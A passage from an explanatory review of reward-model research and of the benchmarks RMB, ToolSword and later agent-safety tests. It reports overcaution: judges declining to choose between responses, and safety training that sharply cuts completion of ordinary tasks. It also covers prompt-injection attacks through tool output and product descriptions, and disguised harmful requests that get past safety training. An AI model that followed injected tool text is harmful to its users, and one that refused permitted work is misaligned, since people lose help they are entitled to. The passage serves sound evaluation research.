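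The dot product of ∇L and ∇J is negative when the two aims agree, because lowering the loss means moving against ∇L and widening the gaps means moving along ∇J. The pairwise loss gives each pair a gradient weight of 1 − σ(d), where d is the gap, so a pair with a gap of 1 has a weight of 0.27. If the trial widening step raises that gap to 1.5, the weight falls to 0.18, and if it lowers the gap to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.38. MetaRM therefore gives more weight to labelled pairs whose gap the widening step lowers.

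The final update also doesn't directly widen the gaps, because the trial step has been discarded by then. Where the loss curves upward along ∇J, the extra term slightly narrows them. MetaRM is better described as training the reward model to keep the labelled pairs in order while its scores for new responses spread out. That may be useful regularization, but the papers describe a different mechanism.

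MetaRM did well in the group's comparisons with ordinary PPO, which GPT-4 judged:

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Helpfulness | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Summaries | 62% | 7% | 31% |

The group also repeated the procedure, adapting the reward model to the latest policy and then running PPO again. On harmlessness, the win rate against the SFT model rose from 44% in the first round to 65% in the second according to GPT-4, and from 48% to 63% according to human judges. Performance began to decline after the third or fourth round.

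Even if MetaRM widens the score gaps between new responses, the higher-scored response may not be the better one. J doesn't use labels, so a reward model that is biased towards long answers can increase J by relying more heavily on length. The labelled pairs are the only check on this, and they come from the old distribution. An accumulation of such errors could explain the later decline, though the experiments do not isolate the cause. Labelling the new responses would address the problem more directly, but it would cost more.

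### Filtering and weighting instead of correcting

In January 2024 the group released its reward-model training code and a copy of HH-RLHF annotated with preference strength, according to *MOSS-RLHF*. Computing preference strength for a new dataset requires training ten reward models. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used only one in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They kept the pairs in which the model's scores for the two responses had the largest absolute difference.

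With all the HH-RLHF data, their Llama-2-7B policy beat the test set's preferred responses 80.1% of the time. With only the filter's top 60% of pairs, it won 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the best random subset. Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter model also improved. These are the best results from several cut-offs, chosen on the same test prompts, so they somewhat overstate performance. Performance fell when the filter kept too little data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

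Unlike the Fudan group's method, the filter ignores the sign of the difference, so it would keep the mislabelled pair about studying and discard the harmless but ambiguous pair about running. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the original labels among the 20% of pairs with the largest differences, so the filter probably keeps some wrong labels. The improvement suggests that removing ambiguous pairs can help even without correcting wrong labels.

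The theoretical argument for the filter is less convincing. It multiplies two averages as though they were independent, although both depend on the same score gaps. Filtering also hardly changed the reward models' actual accuracy. It raised "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model assigns to the preferred response, but that can rise simply because the model has become more confident.

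Instead of a fixed cut-off, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learn how much weight each preference pair should have during training.

### Preferences from forum votes

Two projects from 2025, both with Gui, Zhang and Huang among their authors, looked for training signals on a scale that paid annotation cannot reach. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025), a collaboration with Alibaba's Qwen team, used votes on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Binghai Wang, the first author, had also led the data-quality paper. For each question, the team paired two answers with different net votes and treated the higher-voted one as preferred. It trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs.

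More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving as data increased, while the smallest model did not generalize. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help models of any size.

Style explains part of this. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. It slowly caught up on the second kind, and so agreed less with test judges who continued to favour length. After correcting for style, the largest model looked better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but additional data still showed no benefit.

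Wang, Lin and colleagues also filtered the forum data by removing pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the score of a model trained on Quora votes from 69.0 to 85.4 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. With StackExchange votes, the score rose only from 84.4 to 84.9, probably because that site moderates its content more strictly.

Models trained only on the discarded StackExchange pairs scored about 16 to 20 on RewardBench. Reversing their choices would have given 80 to 84, close to the scores of models trained on the retained pairs. This resembles the earlier result with flipped labels, but the team drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the contradictions are genuine human preferences and that filtering imposes the filtering model's preferences.

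The experiment does not show whether the votes were mistakes or considered judgements. In either case, training only on pairs where a reward model disagrees with people will teach the reverse of that model's preferences. Similarly, poor results from training only on the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF do not prove that every label in it is wrong. The GPT-4 check is better evidence because it assesses the pairs themselves.

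WorldPM is most useful as a starting point for training on other preference data. With 7,000 annotated pairs, starting from WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a code test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 72.2% to 73.5%. Results on safety were mixed. In a reinforcement learning run, a reward model that started from WorldPM improved the policy's scores on the team's five internal tests by 1 to 8 points.

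### Recognizing which model wrote an answer

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, avoided human judgements altogether in the first stage. Their method, POLAR, came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan. It shows the reward model a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and minimizes

−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

One language model wrote A₁ and A₂, and a different one wrote B. The reward model learns to give a higher score when the reference and the candidate come from the same model. The labels contain no noise because they record which model wrote each response, but they don't measure quality. POLAR's training objective is therefore to recognize the source, which was a possible shortcut in the original MOSS reward model.

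The reward model learns to judge quality in a second stage. Human annotators rank three responses to a prompt, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference. During PPO, it scores each new response by its similarity to a good reference answer, so every training prompt needs a reference answer.

The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model chose the better response 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best competing reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Like POLAR, the competing models were given the reference answer, but they had not been trained to use one.

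As the reward model for PPO, POLAR raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. A version of WorldPM ten times POLAR's size raised it to 49.6. In a separate test on InternLM3-8B, POLAR raised the average from 56.5 to 63.2, while ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers left it at 56.4, so such fine-tuning does not account for the gains.

In an ablation on InternLM3-8B, a conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings produced 3.2 of the 6.7 points of improvement, or about half. Reference answers added another 1.0, and the new objective, pre-training on model identity, added 2.4.

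Dou and colleagues also found that accuracy on preference pairs did not predict how well a reward model would work in PPO. Their 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter reward models were about equally accurate, but when used to train Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller led to an average score of 52.7 and the larger to 56.3.

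## Tests of reward models and tool-using agents

A reward model can do well on preference pairs and still train a poor policy, as happened with the 200-step model in the 2023 report. In 2024 the Fudan group published two benchmarks aimed at such gaps between test results and later use. RMB tests reward models on many types of request and checks whether they can pick the best of several responses. ToolSword tests whether language models still behave safely when they can call outside functions, such as a search engine or file operations.

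### Building RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts are sorted into 49 scenarios: 37 for helpfulness, such as fixing code or summarizing a report, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy, self-harm and weapons. The researchers dropped prompts that a weak model already handled well, which left 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 prompts that invite a harmful answer. Fourteen language models of very different quality wrote the responses.

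GPT-4 supplied the labels in two steps. For each prompt, it listed up to five features that a good response should have, then gave each response 1 to 5 points according to how many it had. Two responses with different scores became a preference pair. The team left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more because they would be too easy. The paper's tables add up to 17,131 pairs, slightly fewer than the "over 18,000" in its introduction.

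When two responses to a request for private information are equally harmless, one that offers appropriate guidance gets a higher harmlessness label than a bare refusal. This makes the labels more realistic but more debatable. Three annotators compared 200 sampled pairs, and GPT-4's labels agreed with theirs 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. On RewardBench, an older benchmark that treats safety as a choice between refusing and complying, agreement was 74.8% on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness.

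Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of doubtful labels, a problem the group had earlier tackled using preference strength. They had two models with about 70 billion parameters judge each pair ten times and gave more weight to pairs with consistent verdicts. The weighted scores predicted later performance no better than the unweighted ones. The team suspects that the weighting mostly favoured easy pairs.

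### From pairs to lists

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. RMB includes a test modelled on this, with 3,786 lists that each contain a winner and at least two losers. A reward model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser:

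list accuracy = (1/M) Σᵢ Πⱼ g(winnerᵢ, loserᵢⱼ)

M is the number of lists, and g is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the results within a list, so a single mistake makes the product zero. A model that is right on 81.5% of pairs would pass 66% of lists with two losers if its mistakes were independent. GPT-4o, which has that accuracy on helpfulness pairs, passed 63.9% of the helpfulness lists.

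Lists also make it easier to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one, because the models' scores differ more. On helpfulness, the standard deviation of the scores was 12.1 points for lists and 7.6 for pairs. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations that uses the same pass rule, shows a similar drop in accuracy from pairs to lists. One of its leading reward models was right on 86% of pairs but only 67% of lists.

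Language models prompted to act as judges lost more points than conventional reward models when the test moved from pairs to lists. On harmlessness, the judges lost 22 points on average and the conventional models 16. Different odds of passing by chance may explain part of the difference. A conventional reward model scores every response, which ranks the whole list, so random scores would put the winner first in a third of lists with two losers. A judge compares the winner with each loser separately, and its verdicts may not fit a single ranking, so random verdicts would favor the winner both times in only a quarter of those lists.

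### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The table shows a selection from RMB's original leaderboard of 19 models, in percent:

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 72.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
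| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 | 70.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 | 56.5 |

Starling and Eurus are conventional reward models, and the others are general language models acting as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness but far from the best on harmlessness. Some judges declined to choose between responses to harmful prompts, apparently because of their safety training, and this lowered their scores. Results on harmlessness also varied more across scenarios, and every model was weak on privacy and intellectual property.

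Zhou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can hardly be strong on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best models overall, they found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings on the two goals. But choosing models by their overall average tends to produce a negative correlation, since a model that is weak on one goal can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other. Ranking all 19 models by their published scores gives a correlation of about +0.67, so better reward models were generally better at both. There may still be a trade-off among models of similar overall quality, which is consistent with the contrast between Starling and Eurus, but the leaderboard does not show a general one.

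### Does a high score predict a better policy?

To check RMB's predictive value, the team had conventional reward models choose the best of five responses and scored their choices on three outside tests, two of general ability and one of safety. It then compared the resulting ranking of reward models with their ranking on RMB. The correlations were positive, and generally stronger when RMB used lists of responses rather than pairs. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly with the same test results.

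This supports RMB as a guide to best-of-N sampling, but the leaderboard has only eight conventional reward models, so one or two models changing rank can shift the rank correlation considerably. The check also resembles the list test, since both require a reward model to choose from a fixed set of responses. PPO is a harder case because the policy keeps generating new responses, and training can push it toward the reward model's errors. Zhou and colleagues did not run PPO, which they describe as slow and unstable.

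Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of check on their own benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven outside tests. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

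Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, which matched best-of-N results well but PPO results poorly. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model rather than downloading the reward model. The result also fits the concern behind MetaRM that a reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on.

*RewardBench 2* classifies RMB as a benchmark that reuses prompts and whose labels record preferences rather than correctness. Reused prompts may also appear in downstream tests, which could inflate the correlation between benchmark scores and downstream performance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models and tests them on RMB and other benchmarks, reports that RewardBench 2 correlates better with downstream performance than earlier benchmarks do.

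### Newer scores on RMB

Researchers still use RMB, but their scores are easy to misread because some papers report results for pairs only and others average pairs and lists. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a short set of criteria for each pair and another to judge the responses by them. Its best version, with 14 billion parameters, scored 88.6% on helpfulness and 80.3% on harmlessness. Its figures for older models match RMB's results for pairs, so these scores probably cover pairs only. If so, the system is 7 points ahead of GPT-4o on helpfulness and 1 point behind it on harmlessness.

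A score of 88.6% is also well above 75.4%, the rate at which human annotators agreed with GPT-4's helpfulness labels. Above that level, a higher score may partly mean that a model has learned GPT-4's preferences. The same concern applies to GPT-4o's first place in 2024, since a closely related model had supplied the labels. Some evidence suggests that the bias is not large. When the team replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as the labeller, agreement with unanimous human judgements hardly changed on helpfulness, going from 84.7% to 85.4%, though it fell from 97.6% to 87.1% on harmlessness.

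*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. Its main comparison lists RMB scores of 78.0 for the new model and 64.6 for ArmoRM, an older model trained on the same data. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the new model's is its accuracy on pairs alone and ArmoRM's is an average over pairs and lists. The new model's four RMB scores average 70.4, which is 6 points ahead of ArmoRM instead of 13, and behind GPT-4o.

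The range of scores also indicates when the reward model's verdicts are uncertain. Setting aside the 30% of lists with the least certain verdicts raised accuracy from 65.7% to 72.2% for helpfulness and from 61.2% to 68.2% for harmlessness. A developer could send the uncertain cases to human judges.

### ToolSword

RMB concerns the signal used in training, while *ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, February 2024) tests finished models in a setting their safety training may not have prepared them for. A tool-using model reads a request along with descriptions of the available functions, chooses one, receives its output and writes an answer. *ToolSword* divides this process into three stages (input, execution and output) and has two scenarios for each. The benchmark has 440 test items and 100 tools, and the team tested 11 models on it, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-chat.

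The input stage uses requests that a model should refuse. The execution stage tests the choice of tool, first with misleading names and then with tools whose descriptions warn of harm. At the output stage, a tool returns either harmful text or false and contradictory information. The table gives failure rates in percent for five of the six scenarios, each with 55 items:

| Scenario | GPT-4 | Average of models | Humans |
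|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 63.64 | 62.64 | 3.64 |
| Misleading tool names | 100 | 94.54 | 0 |
| Tools described as risky | 100 | 81.82 | 0 |
| Harmful text from a tool | 100 | 90.71 | 0 |
| False or conflicting information from a tool | 100 | 96.23 | 29.09 |

For plainly harmful requests, the failure rate is the attack success rate, meaning the share of unsafe requests that a model fails to refuse. GPT-4 failed on 35 of the 55 requests. It refused only three outright, and in the other 17 cases it removed the harmful part and carried out the rest, which Ye and colleagues count as safe but unintended. Qwen-chat-72B failed on three requests and the human participants failed on two. Four of the five models built specially for tool use refused none. The sixth scenario disguises harmful requests to get past safety training, and the models failed more than half the time on average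 with each type of disguise.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed much less often when Ye and colleagues gave them the same requests without tools. The differences were largest on plainly harmful requests. For one type of disguised request, GPT-3.5-turbo's failure rate rose from 12.73% without tools to 100% with them.

This is evidence that refusal learned in conversation does not fully carry over to tool use, but some of the increase may come from differences in the prompt and the scoring. The prompt in the tool condition also tells the model that it is an expert in using tools to handle queries. Any function call that serves a harmful request counts as a failure, even if the function would return nothing dangerous.

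In the output stage, the models passed on almost everything the tools returned. Both GPT models could answer the common-sense questions correctly without a tool, yet both repeated the tool's false answer every time. The humans' 29.09% failure rate equals the share of these questions that people couldn't answer unaided, so the false information apparently misled none of them. None of the models detected contradictions in a tool's results, such as several prices for gasoline in New York on the same day. They tended to report whichever figure came first.

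### Unsafe or merely incapable?

The scenario with misleading names shows how hard it is to separate safety from capability. Ye and colleagues swapped the names of tools without changing their functions, so that "read_file" deletes a file and "delete_file" reads it. Each tool's description states its real function, so a model can choose correctly by following the descriptions. The GPT models made no mistakes with the original names and chose wrongly every time after the swap. In a real system this error could destroy data, but it is a failure of capability, because the model attempts the user's request and misjudges the documentation.

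The tests with risky tools come closer to measuring safety. One such tool is a code generator whose description warns that it always produces malware, so the safe response is not to use it. GPT-4 used risky tools in all 55 cases. This result doesn't show whether it overlooked the warnings or noticed them and went ahead, and those two problems would need different remedies. Among the Qwen-chat models, the failure rate rose from 54.55% with 7 billion parameters to 87.27% with 72 billion, so the more capable model was not more cautious.

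A model can appear safe because it lacks ability. ChatGLM-3-6B, the smallest model tested, had one of the lowest failure rates for harmful tool output, at 65.45%, but it recognized the content as dangerous in only 1.82% of cases. In 27.28% of cases, it stopped after the tool returned its output.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found related problems in newer benchmarks. They audited four benchmarks, not including ToolSword, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models in the audit, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks.

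R-Judge, which tests whether models can label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, has a different flaw. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so such a model would score 0.690, higher than five models that do distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

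ToolSword has a similar weakness. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful requests, risky tools and harmful tool output, and the safety scores include no harmless requests to expose this. It would still fail the test with misleading names, which requires choosing the correct tool.

The audit also shows how unreliable comparisons among a few models can be. With seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognizing safe records in R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. ToolSword also tested a small group, 11 models, and its conclusion that larger models are not necessarily safer is based on three versions of Qwen-chat.

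The test has 55 items per scenario, enough to show that GPT-4 did far worse than people but too few to measure the gap precisely. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's 63.64% runs from about 50% to 75%, and Qwen-chat-72B and the humans differ by a single request. Ye and colleagues scored the results by hand, which let them distinguish cases such as the 17 requests GPT-4 altered but makes the test harder for others to repeat exactly.

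### Agents in 2026

ToolSword tested models from 2023, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Newer tests suggest that the underlying problems remain. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) placed seven agents, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in simulated food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Across 750 tasks, attacks made the agents break a safety rule 25% to 60% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and two people checked each verdict, correcting fewer than 5%.

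The agents' weak point was again their trust in tool output. In the in-store tasks, attacks that placed hostile text in the surroundings, such as in a product description, succeeded only 16% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks that altered tool output or the agent's own instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time against several models. These rates measure vulnerability to deliberate attacks, some of which require extensive access to the system, not how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Agents that looked safe on AgentHarm's openly harmful tasks could still be vulnerable to these attacks.

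Training can make agents refuse more, but often at a high price. *AgentDoG 1.5*, a 2026 project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports what happened when its developers trained Qwen3.5-4B for safety:

| Training | Harmful tasks refused (AgentHarm) | Successful attacks (AgentDojo) | Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 10.5% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuning on safe examples | 75.0% | 0.7% | 42.5% |
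| Reinforcement learning | 59.1% | 4.6% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 2.8% | 53.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for both safety and useful work, preserved the agent's usefulness on this test but improved safety less. On AgentDyn, another test of ordinary tasks, reinforcement learning alone also reduced completion sharply, from 49.4% to 19.4%.
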